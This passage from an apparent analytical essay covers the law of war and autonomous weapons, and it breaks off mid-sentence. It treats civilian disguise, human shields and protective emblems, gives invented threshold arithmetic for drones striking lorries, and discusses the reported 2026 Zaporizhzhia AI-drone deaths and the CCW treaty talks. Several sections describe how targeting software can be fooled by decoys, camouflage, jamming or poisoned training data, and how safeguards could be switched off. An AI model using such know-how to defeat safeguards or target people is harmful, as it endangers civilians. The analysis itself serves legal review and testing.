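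The threat of prosecution may not deter much either. According to *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023), members of state armed forces keep their combatant immunity even if they fail to distinguish themselves from civilians, but lawyers often assume that the crime of perfidy is enough to deter them. Punishing attempted perfidy would extend that deterrent to failed ambushes, but not to a driver who only wants to get past a drone, because he doesn't intend to kill, injure or capture anyone.

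Using human shields is always unlawful. Article 51(7), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, bars both sides from using civilians to make a place immune from attack. Just Security cites the same prohibition in Rule 97 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Bouchié de Belle argues that shielding isn't perfidy, because the civilians are real and the enemy is not deceived about them.

### What the attacker still owes civilians

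Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, the enemy's violations do not release an attacker from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If an army disguises five of its lorries as civilian ones, the real civilian lorries around them on the road keep their protection.

| The enemy's conduct | The rule for the enemy | What the attacker still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | Lawful | Feasible checks that the target is military |
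| Civilian disguise | Unlawful as a way to kill, injure or capture; also unlawful for troops who are attacking or preparing to, with a limited exception if they carry arms openly | Protection for real civilians, and civilian treatment in case of doubt |
| A false red cross | Always unlawful | Protection for real medical units, even if nobody has reported their location |
| Feigned surrender | Unlawful as a way to kill, injure or capture | Protection for anyone who clearly surrenders |
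| Human shields | Always unlawful | Weighing the expected harm to the shields as harm to civilians |

Human shields do not make a military objective immune from attack. The attacker may still strike it if the expected harm to the shields and other civilians is not excessive. A drone that never attacked with a civilian nearby would be more cautious than the law requires, and an enemy could always prevent it from attacking by using human shields.

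Lawyers disagree about whether civilians who volunteer as human shields lose their protection from attack. Israel's High Court held in 2006 that people who shield a terrorist organisation of their own free will take a direct part in hostilities, which would mean they lose it. Schmitt has compared such volunteers to air defences. Bouchié de Belle replies that they only stand there and pose no immediate threat to anyone, and that volunteering would be pointless if an attacker could lawfully target them. She would treat people who physically block infantry differently from people who stand near the target of an air strike, because the latter are only a legal obstacle. A camera can't show whether the people on a bridge chose to be there, so a drone should count them all as protected civilians.

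Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy and the unit then ignores a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Sentries, light weapons for self-defence and wounded soldiers inside do not count as harmful acts, so a drone's detection of armed men at a clinic's door would not show that the clinic had lost its protection. The drone could hardly deliver a warning and judge the reply, so people must decide whether the protection has ended.

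Because a drone can't take prisoners, a soldier might raise his hands in surrender while it circles and pick up his rifle when it leaves. Article 41 protects him only while he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape, so he loses that protection if he aims the rifle while the drone is still there. If the drone has gone, the attacker has missed one target. Killing people with raised hands because some of them are pretending would be worse, since enemy soldiers would then have no reason to surrender.

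### Disguise and shields in past wars

Armies and armed groups have long exploited their enemies' caution. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq announced that it would use prisoners of war as shields and placed foreign hostages near dams, oil refineries and steel mills. During the siege of Sarajevo in 1995, Serbian forces chained UN observers to military sites to deter air strikes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, paramilitary fighters hid among civilians and forced some to shelter them. Bouchié de Belle, who collects these cases, also describes people who volunteered as shields, such as the Serbian civilians who stood on Belgrade's bridges in 1999.

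In a 1972 case cited by Case Matrix Network, Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not pose as civilians while carrying out military operations.

These cases are good evidence that some forces will put civilians in danger for protection. But the methods were used to influence people, so the cases don't show how often they would succeed against software. A person can infer from the chains that an observer is a hostage. A drone that only detects "person near target" would treat the hostage and a passer-by alike. That is enough to protect the hostage, but the operator wouldn't learn from it what the enemy is doing.

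### Five lorries among a hundred

In an invented example, an army moves supplies in 5 lorries that a drone can't distinguish from 100 civilian lorries on the same road. Each lorry has about a 4.8 per cent chance of being military. If the drone attacked them all, it would destroy 20 civilian lorries for every military one. Under the formula for the attack threshold, this is justified only if destroying a civilian lorry is less than one twentieth as bad as letting a military one through.

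Disguise protects the army's lorries as long as their share of the traffic does not exceed the attack threshold, which here is a true probability.

| Attack threshold | Military lorries that can hide among 100 civilian ones | Civilian lorries hit per military one at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 24 |

If the threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.50, or even to 0.20, the drone still does not attack the five military lorries. It attacks them only when the threshold falls below 0.048, and it then attacks the 100 civilian lorries too. No threshold lets it destroy mostly military lorries, because it has no information that distinguishes them from the civilian ones.

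If the army learns that the threshold is 0.04, it can also keep one lorry at home, so that the other four make up only 3.8 per cent of the traffic. Or it can send all five when the road is busier. Among 200 civilian lorries, they make up 2.4 per cent. A lower threshold therefore encourages the army to travel among more civilians, which puts more of them at risk if the drone's estimate of the traffic is out of date.

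Attacking every lorry to deter disguise would be unlawful, because each lorry is very probably civilian and Article 51(8) preserves the duties owed to the drivers. The policy might also fail to deter the army, although copying civilian lorries would gain it nothing and civilians might eventually be safer if it stopped. The army would have to believe the threat, which the drone could prove only by destroying about 100 civilian lorries along with the army's five. Without disguise, the army might still have lost three of the five, if the drone attacked them at the same rate as the fuel trucks in the earlier example, 60 in 100. An army that cares little for the civilian drivers, or expects their deaths to turn opinion against the attacker, might therefore keep its disguise.

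### Better evidence and costlier disguise

A second kind of evidence can let the drone attack military lorries while hitting fewer civilian ones than it would with a lower threshold. Suppose there are 5 military lorries and 100 civilian ones, and a new sensor flags 80 per cent of the military lorries and 4 per cent of the civilian ones. If the drone attacked every flagged lorry, it would hit 4 military lorries and 4 civilian ones on average. Now suppose the drone attacks only if a second check also flags the lorry, and this check has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first. The drone would then hit 3.2 military lorries and 0.16 civilian ones on average, so about 95 per cent of its attacks would be correct and the threshold could stay at 0.90.

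The assumption that the two checks are independent is fragile, because one tarpaulin might hide the features that both look for. Testers therefore have to measure the two together on disguised vehicles. Some evidence is harder to hide than shape or paint. The sign on a lorry's side hardly matters if reconnaissance aircraft watched it load at an army fuel depot and never lost sight of it.

The attacker can also try to reduce what an enemy gains from disguise. Suppose an army sends out 10 fuel trucks, and the drone attacks 60 per cent of those that look military and 4 per cent of those that look civilian. If every attack succeeds, about 4 truckloads arrive without disguise and 9.6 with it. If inspections force the army to replace each truck with a small civilian van that carries half as much, 4.8 truckloads arrive. That is still more than without disguise, but it is half what the army would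 receive with well-disguised trucks, and the drone hasn't attacked any more civilians.

An attacker that controls part of the route can have people at checkpoints look inside lorries. Elsewhere it has fewer options. It might announce separate roads or hours for civilian traffic, but this burdens civilians, and some will not hear the announcement. A civilian lorry is still civilian if its driver uses the road at the wrong hour, perhaps because he is late or frightened.

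### Weapons that refuse protected symbols

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building limited restraint into weapons in general. People would choose the target, as they usually do now, and the weapon could cancel an attack but not start one. If it detected an unexpected red cross, protected site or sign of surrender at the target, it would override the order and follow a failsafe instruction.

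They contrast this with Arkin's more ambitious design, which tries to work out everything that the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. A short list of things never to attack needs much less interpretation. A later paper that Scholz co-wrote, *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), sets out eight combinations of what the object really is, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. The machine's refusal changes the outcome in only two of them. It prevents an attack on a protected object when the operator hasn't recognised the protection, and it prevents an attack on a military target when the operator has identified the target correctly but the machine wrongly perceives it as protected.

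Enemy soldiers may paint red crosses on their vehicles to stop a cautious weapon from attacking. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is unlawful and easy to notice. They say commanders can check suspicious emblems against the Red Cross's information and use surveillance to look for further cases. Their weapon also reacts only to *unexpected* signs of protection, so people who have already established that a site's emblem is false can account for this when they choose the target. The weapon logs each refusal for later review.

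This works fairly well for a planned strike on a fixed site. It works less well for the fuel-truck drone, which finds its own targets, because nobody has examined the trucks beforehand and every red cross it encounters is unexpected. Checking a list of medical units doesn't settle the matter either, because the Protocol invites armies to report where their units are but still protects those that haven't been reported. A red cross that isn't on any list may be fraudulent or may belong to a clinic that opened that morning, which is a reason to have a person investigate.

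The exception for expected emblems can also fail. If a planner wrongly records a real hospital as a disguised headquarters, the safeguard will not stop the attack. A second person should therefore have to confirm that an emblem is false before anyone overrides the safeguard.

Still, a weapon that already spares civilian-looking lorries gives an army little reason to misuse red crosses, because a dairy company's sign on a lorry would attract less attention and carry less legal risk. Refusing to attack the emblem mostly adds protection for real medical units, which need that protection. Devitt and colleagues report that the Saudi-led coalition mistakenly attacked several hospitals in Yemen that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. They also show examples of a standard detector finding red crosses on tents and trucks and recognising people with raised hands, but they give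 no error rates. Infrared sensors, which many modern militaries use, may not detect the coloured marking.

### An emblem that machines can check

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest adding an electronic emblem to the painted one. In their design, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The approaching weapon uses this signal and its own GPS position to locate the hospital, then checks a database for a protected facility registered there. If it finds one, it sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. When the tag replies, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the area.

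Each emblem would carry a digital certificate, like those web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A central authority could issue certificates and revoke them when someone misused an emblem, or revoke every emblem held by an offending side. Hinck and colleagues prefer a neutral body such as the ICRC to a blockchain, a shared database without a central owner. The hard part is getting hostile parties to agree on who has misused an emblem, which software can't do. Revoking every emblem on one side would also endanger its real hospitals, which would still be protected by law.

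The researchers acknowledge that their emblem could invite more misuse than paint does. A person can often tell that a painted cross is on the wrong kind of building. A signal that automatically stops weapons would be more valuable to an enemy and harder to photograph as evidence. A drone might turn away from a false emblem without its operators finding out. An enemy could also block a hospital's signal and expose it to attack, or an attacker could switch off the feature that makes its own weapons obey the signal and blame a software fault.

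Certificates deal with simple forgery, but they depend on information that a weapon may not have. A drone without a radio link can't query the database, and a list it stored before launch may not include clinics opened or certificates revoked since then. Designers would also have to compress the certificates, because a standard one takes up one to two kilobytes and a tag without its own power source holds about one.

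Whatever the technology, a missing signal must never count as evidence that a building is military, because hospitals lose power and some will never receive a transmitter. Hinck and colleagues consider the reverse arrangement for people, in which every portable weapon in the world would carry an electronic tag and drones would spare anyone without a tag. This would protect civilians by default, but also any fighter who carried an untagged rifle. Hinck and colleagues say the scheme would need the cooperation of all nations and changes to all existing weapons, which makes it very unlikely.

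### Whether jamming creates safe areas

If a weapon acts more cautiously when evidence is poor, an enemy seems to benefit from making the evidence worse. Oktenli considers this objection to his own proposal in his Modern War Institute article. The objection is that if a weapon loses permission to attack when its sensors, navigation or radio link degrade, an enemy will jam continuously and create a safe area.

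He replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that keeping full permission to attack would not defeat the jamming. It would only let the weapon attack when it is unsure of its target. A weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the failed evidence. It can keep following the target or move elsewhere, and it might still attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors confirm them.

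To test his reply, suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation along three of the ten kilometres of road the fuel trucks use. If the drone can't tell whether it is still inside the permitted area, it must not attack, so the trucks are safe from it for those three kilometres. It can follow them and attack after they leave the jammed stretch, provided it hasn't lost track of them. If the jamming covers all ten kilometres, the drone may never be able to attack. Oktenli's answer limits the area where the trucks are safe but doesn't eliminate it, and a commander who must stop the fuel needs another way to do so.

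The recovery rule, which restores permission to fire only after good evidence has lasted for some time, creates a harder problem. The rule is meant to stop an enemy from manipulating when the weapon may fire. But if every interruption restarts the count, brief interruptions can keep permission withdrawn even though the drone sees well most of the time. The problem is more serious because, as Oktenli warns, intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Shortening the recovery period would make the weapon harder to keep idle but easier to trick into attacking early.

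Where civilians use the road, it is better for the drone to stay idle and miss a fuel truck than to destroy a milk tanker. A gun that protects a ship from missiles is different, because an enemy who kept it idle could kill the crew. That danger is a good reason to give the gun independent sensors on board, but it doesn't justify letting the fuel-truck drone guess. Oktenli's case rests on argument, and only trials could show how often a given recovery rule leaves a weapon idle under interference.

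### How an enemy exploits a permissive weapon

An enemy can also exploit a weapon that attacks readily. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used inflatable tanks and dummy landing craft to mislead German commanders about where the invasion would come. A decoy works when the enemy mistakes it for the real thing, and a weapon that needs less evidence to attack is more likely to make that mistake.

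In an invented example, 5 military trucks and 20 decoys are spread over an area. The attacker has 10 munitions, which can each attack once and which encounter the objects in random order.

| | Permissive weapon | Cautious weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trucks it attacks | 90% | 60% |
| Share of decoys it attacks | 80% | 10% |
| Munitions used | 10 | About 5 |
| Trucks attacked | About 2 | 3 |

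The permissive weapon would attack 4.5 trucks and 16 decoys if it had enough munitions. With only ten, it attacks about two trucks and wastes the rest on decoys. The cautious weapon attacks more trucks with half as many munitions. The permissive weapon would have done better without decoys, so its advantage depends on the enemy not trying to deceive it.

Decoys are lawful, and hitting one in an empty field harms nobody. But a decoy beside a farmhouse can draw a warhead towards the people inside, and this is more likely if the weapon has a low confidence threshold for attacking.

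An enemy might even want the weapon to hit civilians. Devitt and colleagues imagine an enemy making a hospital's emblem unreadable to a drone, so that anyone relying on the drone's images mistakes the hospital for a military target. A separate record of the hospital's location would contradict the images and prompt people to look again. ARI warns of a slower method, in which an enemy corrupts the software's training data so that it consistently mistakes some civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. Neither the software nor its operator could detect the error at the time.

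An enemy could plausibly want to provoke a wrongful attack, because it can turn allies and public opinion against the force that carried it out and may lead that force to ground the weapon. An earlier section recommended suspending every munition that runs the same software after one confirmed wrongful attack. An enemy who knew of that rule could take the whole fleet out of use by provoking a single attack on civilians. Suspension is still right, because other munitions could be about to make the same mistake. But an armed force should be able to investigate quickly and to defend itself by other means in the meantime.

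Galliott and Scholz consider sabotage of the safeguard itself, which they call a crime if it is done to cause a humanitarian disaster. But they point out that the disaster can happen only if the force using the weapon has already overlooked the target's protected status. A commander who relies on a drone to notice a hospital has too few safeguards even without sabotage.

### Tests of altered appearance

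The best-known evidence that small changes can deceive image recognition comes from road signs. Galliott and Scholz describe two experiments from 2017 and 2018 with opposite results. In one, researchers altered stop signs to look weathered, and the software classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A second team tested the same kind of altered sign on software that has to find the sign in the picture before classifying it. That software recognised the stop sign every time, including in live trials.

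The second team blamed the set-up of the first experiment, where the researchers had cropped and rescaled each sign before the software saw it. A camera on a moving vehicle sees the sign from changing distances and angles, and an alteration has to work at all of them. This suggests that a deception that works in a laboratory may fail outdoors. Outdoor deception may still be possible, and Galliott and Scholz ask for more research.

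ARI's 2026 paper still cites tape on a stop sign as evidence that such software is easy to fool, without mentioning the contrary result. Its broader point is sound, because an enemy with an intelligence service can study a weapon for months, while the stop sign researchers had only a few signs and a camera. ARI also argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise tricks that software misses. People would recognise a stop sign with tape on it, but a vehicle painted convincingly as a dairy truck would fool them too.

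The evidence for ordinary camouflage is stronger and more recent. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues described earlier, a detector did much worse on camouflaged military vehicles, and extra training recovered less than half of the loss. Nobody had designed that camouflage to deceive the detector, so an enemy who studied the software might make more effective camouflage.

The evidence is uneven across the different kinds of exploitation:

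| Kind of exploitation | What people have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Human shields | Repeated use against human attackers | How armies would use them against autonomous weapons |
| Civilian disguise | Use in war, with at least one court ruling | How many targets a cautious weapon would miss because of it |
| False electronic emblems | Misuse of painted emblems | Misuse of electronic ones, which are still a proposal |
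| Camouflage | Large losses of accuracy in tests | The effect of camouflage that an enemy designs for a particular weapon |
| Small alterations to an object | Complete success in one road-sign test and none in another | Whether such alterations work on weapons in the field |
| Provoked attacks on civilians | Mistaken strikes on marked hospitals, with no enemy deception needed | Whether an enemy could cause such strikes at will |

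A commander cannot tell from these results how many targets a weapon would miss because of deception at a given threshold. An armed force could estimate this by testing the weapon against people trying to deceive it and counting both the targets it misses and the civilian objects it attacks.

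## Restricting targets, place and time, and approving the weapon for use

A commander can limit what kinds of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, and how many attacks it may make. These limits still protect civilians when the confidence scores are wrong. For example, keeping the weapon away from school buses protects them even if the software would confidently mistake one for an armoured vehicle, an error that a high attack threshold would not catch.

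### Fewer buses, same software

In Trumbull's example, with 3 armoured vehicles and 30 school buses in the area, only about half of the drone's reports of armoured vehicles are correct. If limits on place and hour leave 1 bus instead of 30, we should expect 2.97 correct reports and 0.1 false ones with the same software, so about 97 per cent are correct.

To get the same result with all 30 buses still there, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10 per cent to about 0.33 per cent without missing any more armoured vehicles, which a higher threshold cannot do.

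| What remains in the area | Correct reports expected | False reports expected | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 armoured vehicles, 30 buses | 2.97 | 3 | 50% |
| 1.5 armoured vehicles, 15 buses (average) | 1.49 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 armoured vehicle, 1 bus | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 3 armoured vehicles, 1 bus | 2.97 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 3 armoured vehicles, 0.3 buses (average) | 2.97 | 0.03 | 99% |

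If a headquarters requires 99 per cent of reports to be correct, one remaining bus is still too many. To meet that requirement, the area could contain either an average of at most 0.3 buses, meaning one bus on about three missions in ten, or one bus and at least 10 armoured vehicles.

The second row shows that if a commander halves a search area where buses and armoured vehicles are evenly spread, the drone makes half as many mistakes, but half its reports are still false. The share of false reports falls only if the smaller area excludes a larger proportion of the buses than of the armoured vehicles.

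A limit on the number of attacks also caps the number of wrongful attacks, which no threshold can do. Ten drones with one warhead each can make at most ten wrongful attacks, however badly their software fails.

### Night flights, schools and smaller warheads

In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull suggests three restrictions for his drone. Its operators could fly it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. They could locate schools and program the drone not to fly within 500 feet of them, since school buses are usually parked there overnight. In a town, they could choose a smaller munition to reduce the blast around a real armoured vehicle.

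These restrictions deal with different harms. Flying at night makes it less likely that an attack on a bus kills children, but the drone may still attack the bus. The zone around schools is meant to prevent that attack. The smaller munition protects people near a correctly identified target but does little for passengers on a misidentified bus.

Each restriction also depends on a fact that can change. A driver may take a school bus home, or the authorities may use school buses to evacuate a town after dark. The map may leave out a school that moved into a church hall after shelling damaged its building. If testers measured the 10 per cent error rate only in daylight, nobody knows the rate at night, when the drone may depend on an infrared camera.

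The 500-foot rule also limits only where the drone flies, not where it attacks. From 600 feet away, the drone could still detect and attack a bus near a school. A rule limiting where the drone may attack would be safer, and should stop all attacks if the drone can no longer tell where it is.

Restrictions also let lawful targets escape. Armoured vehicles that move by day are safe from a drone that flies only at night, and an enemy who learns about the zones around schools may park beside a school. That would endanger children and could violate the enemy's own duties. But a restriction on one weapon doesn't apply to others, so a commander who needs to stop those vehicles can send a weapon whose operator sees the target and its surroundings before attacking, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

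### Why long missions need tighter limits

Trumbull also imagines a drone that circles for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for enemy tanks. It might find a tank in an open field where armies are fighting, with no civilians nearby, or it might find the same tank driving through a city. The drone could identify the tank correctly in both places, but the expected harm to civilians would be very different, and the commander doesn't know at launch which attack to assess.

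A shorter mission leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date. For example, a traffic count taken at six in the morning gives some idea of the traffic at seven, but very little idea of the traffic at five in the afternoon.

The target's legal status can change too, as with the bus that had stopped carrying troops. Suppose an army column has to cross a bridge at dawn, and by noon only refugees are crossing. A time limit would prevent an attack at noon, and so would a rule that autonomous weapons may not attack bridges.

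Tanks and warships are military by nature, so restricting a weapon to such objects removes the question of how the enemy is using them. The weapon can still mistake something else for a tank.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike, 6 July 2026

A recent case shows how much can depend on the choice of target category. Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia from the morning of 6 July, according to the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, quoted in IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. The attacks were part of a wider campaign. TSN's *РФ вгатила по заправці у Запоріжжі*, a Ukrainian report from the same day, cites a Le Monde count of more than 150 petrol stations targeted in two months.

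One group of about six small fixed-wing drones flew in without transmitting radio signals. The operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line without designating a specific object there as the target. As one drone approached, its software chose a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. According to Hindustan Times, it struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

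Fedorov at first reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. Three people eventually died: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets was a second-year accounting student who also worked and danced, according to her university's tribute, reprinted in OBOZ.UA's *У нее было много планов*. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for murder and violations of the laws of war.

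The account of how the drone chose its target comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this drone and others of its type, called Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs.

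A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been flying a fixed route to a fixed point. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains this and says the software was the more important evidence. The minicomputer was unencrypted, so the experts could read its code and the terrain images it used for navigation. They said the code showed that its makers had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

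This is strong evidence of what the drones could do, but weaker evidence of what this one did in its last seconds. The Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. No recording of that drone's scores is public. Outlook India (2026) notes that the assessment comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, but in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this only holds if the findings are confirmed.

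### What a stricter threshold could have changed

If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, three things led to the deaths, and only one of them had anything to do with a threshold.

| Stage | What probably happened | Evidence | Effect of a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of category** | People trained the software to attack propane tanks and sent the drone to a petrol station | Code and terrain images that Ukrainian experts read | None |
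| **Identification** | The software took an object at the station for a propane tank, perhaps correctly | Inference from the code and the destination | The drone might have held fire if its score was low |
| **Accuracy** | The drone hit the building next door | Damage at the scene | None |

If the software correctly recognised a propane tank, a better classifier would have been just as dangerous, and might have recognised tanks at more petrol stations. A low confidence score could have stopped the attack, but the drone would still have been carrying explosives over a city with no link to an operator. Some drones that failed to explode came down largely intact, which is dangerous for whoever finds them.

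The choice of category was the most serious failure. A petrol station normally serves civilians, so an attacker who is in doubt must treat it as civilian. It can become a military objective if, for example, it supplies army vehicles, but someone would need information about that particular station to know that. TSN reports that a Ukrainian commander had told his soldiers six weeks earlier not to meet at petrol stations near the front. His order suggests that some soldiers had done so, but it isn't evidence that this station was a military objective. Even if it was one, the attackers would have had to weigh the expected harm to customers, staff and the people next door.

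Two restrictions would have prevented this attack if the attackers had obeyed them: limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude propane tanks, and banning the weapon's use in cities. A state that deliberately attacks civilian fuel supplies is unlikely to accept either restriction, so they mainly help armed forces that are trying to obey the law.

If the reports about it are accurate, an earlier Ukrainian test had the opposite problem, because the mission was limited in place but had almost no target profile. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years before. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. Few civilians may have been left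 at that part of the front, but there could have been medics, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, whom the law also protects. A weapon needs adequate limits on both place and target, because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

### Limits that states have proposed

Of the main proposals, the ICRC's (2026) has the strictest limits. It would ban targeting people and ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and only within limits on duration, location and scale.

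Most governments that want a treaty are not asking to ban all autonomous weapons. Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria said a protocol should separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Such a protocol could allow ship defences and ban weapons that seek out and attack people.

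The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't ban any category of target. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also said these weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of the meeting.

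Other large states are harder to classify. China says relevant weapons must remain under human control and supports negotiations within the same UN framework, but in September it asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wants rules on the use and effects of autonomous weapons rather than a blanket ban on military AI.

The practical differences are clearer if we apply the proposals to the fuel-truck drone on a road that civilian tankers also use:

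| Position | What limits the drone | Probable result on that road |
|---|---|---|
| **ICRC** | Only objects military by nature, and no use where civilian objects could be expected to trigger it | Prohibited |
| **States seeking a treaty** | A binding line that they have still to negotiate | Depends on where they draw the line |
| **United States** | Existing law, human judgement, testing and internal review | Possible, if reviewers accept the error rate |
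| **Russia** | Existing law, with forms of control that each state chooses | Left to the state that uses it |

The ICRC's proposal has the advantage that a commander could apply it without calculating probabilities. But it would also rule out some lawful and useful attacks, such as a strike on a civilian lorry that reconnaissance has shown to be carrying ammunition. That restriction seems acceptable, because an attacker with such good information about one lorry can usually have a person designate it as the target.

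### The September text

After three years of work, government experts in Geneva adopted a non-binding text by consensus on 5 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework with 128 member states that also produced the 1996 landmine protocol.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, described the contents to the preparatory meeting. The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them. It requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

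That last requirement is the most useful one for a legal reviewer. If nobody can estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will attack on a given road, it's hard to argue that anyone understands its expected effects there.

Other useful passages were removed in the final days. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or design and development. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames states including Russia and the United States. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

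The experts' working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by stating that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does. Any state could therefore reopen a paragraph that the group had provisionally accepted months before.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control throughout a weapon's use. So two armies could both say they follow the text even if one has a person approve every strike and the other only has a person launch the drone.

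### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations, but ended without a mandate for them. Member states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

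Support for binding rules was much wider than the result suggests. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. By November, reports put the number at around 100. The ICRC says 163 states supported an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, but that resolution called for an "instrument", which need not be a treaty.

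The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that several formal meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections over procedure. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, but it was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

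Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the mandate requires the experts to develop an instrument, which earlier ones did not, but the states that stopped a treaty mandate in November can also stop a treaty in 2028.

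Even a treaty would be hard to enforce. Often the only way to tell whether a drone chose its own target is to examine its software, which manufacturers could easily encrypt in the next model. Export controls offer little help. Hindustan Times notes that neither of the two main international arrangements covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

Until at least 2028, then, the limits on a particular weapon will come from existing law and from whoever approves it.

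### Legal review before the contract

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming attacks.

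One review can cover a rifle for decades of use in many places, but it can't do the same for the fuel-truck drone, because a new target profile, threshold or software version changes what the drone will attack. The reviewer should therefore approve a specific combination of drone, software, target profile and operating conditions, rather than the drone in general.

The timing of the review also matters. Trumbull points out that commanders can restrict a weapon's area or change its munition only if its makers have built in those options, and that operators need training to use them. If the reviewer first sees the drone after the factory has finished 1,000 of them, and it has no way to exclude an area around a school, the reviewer can only reject it or accept the risk. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, made a similar point about procurement at the expert talks in March 2026. Its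 event notice on the UNODA page describes procurement as the stage when armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

Reviewers can also work through realistic missions. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has developed a field manual with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with legal questions, and ran workshops on some of them during the August and September session. A reviewer could ask what the fuel-truck drone would do, given its settings, if a curfew ended early or a military truck parked beside a clinic.

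### Tests against people who adapt

Directive 3000.09 requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A fixed set of photographs can't meet this standard, because they don't change in response to what the weapon does. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 specifically covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

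A better test needs a team that plays the enemy, sees which trucks the drone attacks and then tries something else. It should have several rounds, and testers should measure errors on civilian vehicles after each one. In an invented example, the opposing team disguises its fuel trucks as dairy tankers, and the developers then retrain the software to recognise them:

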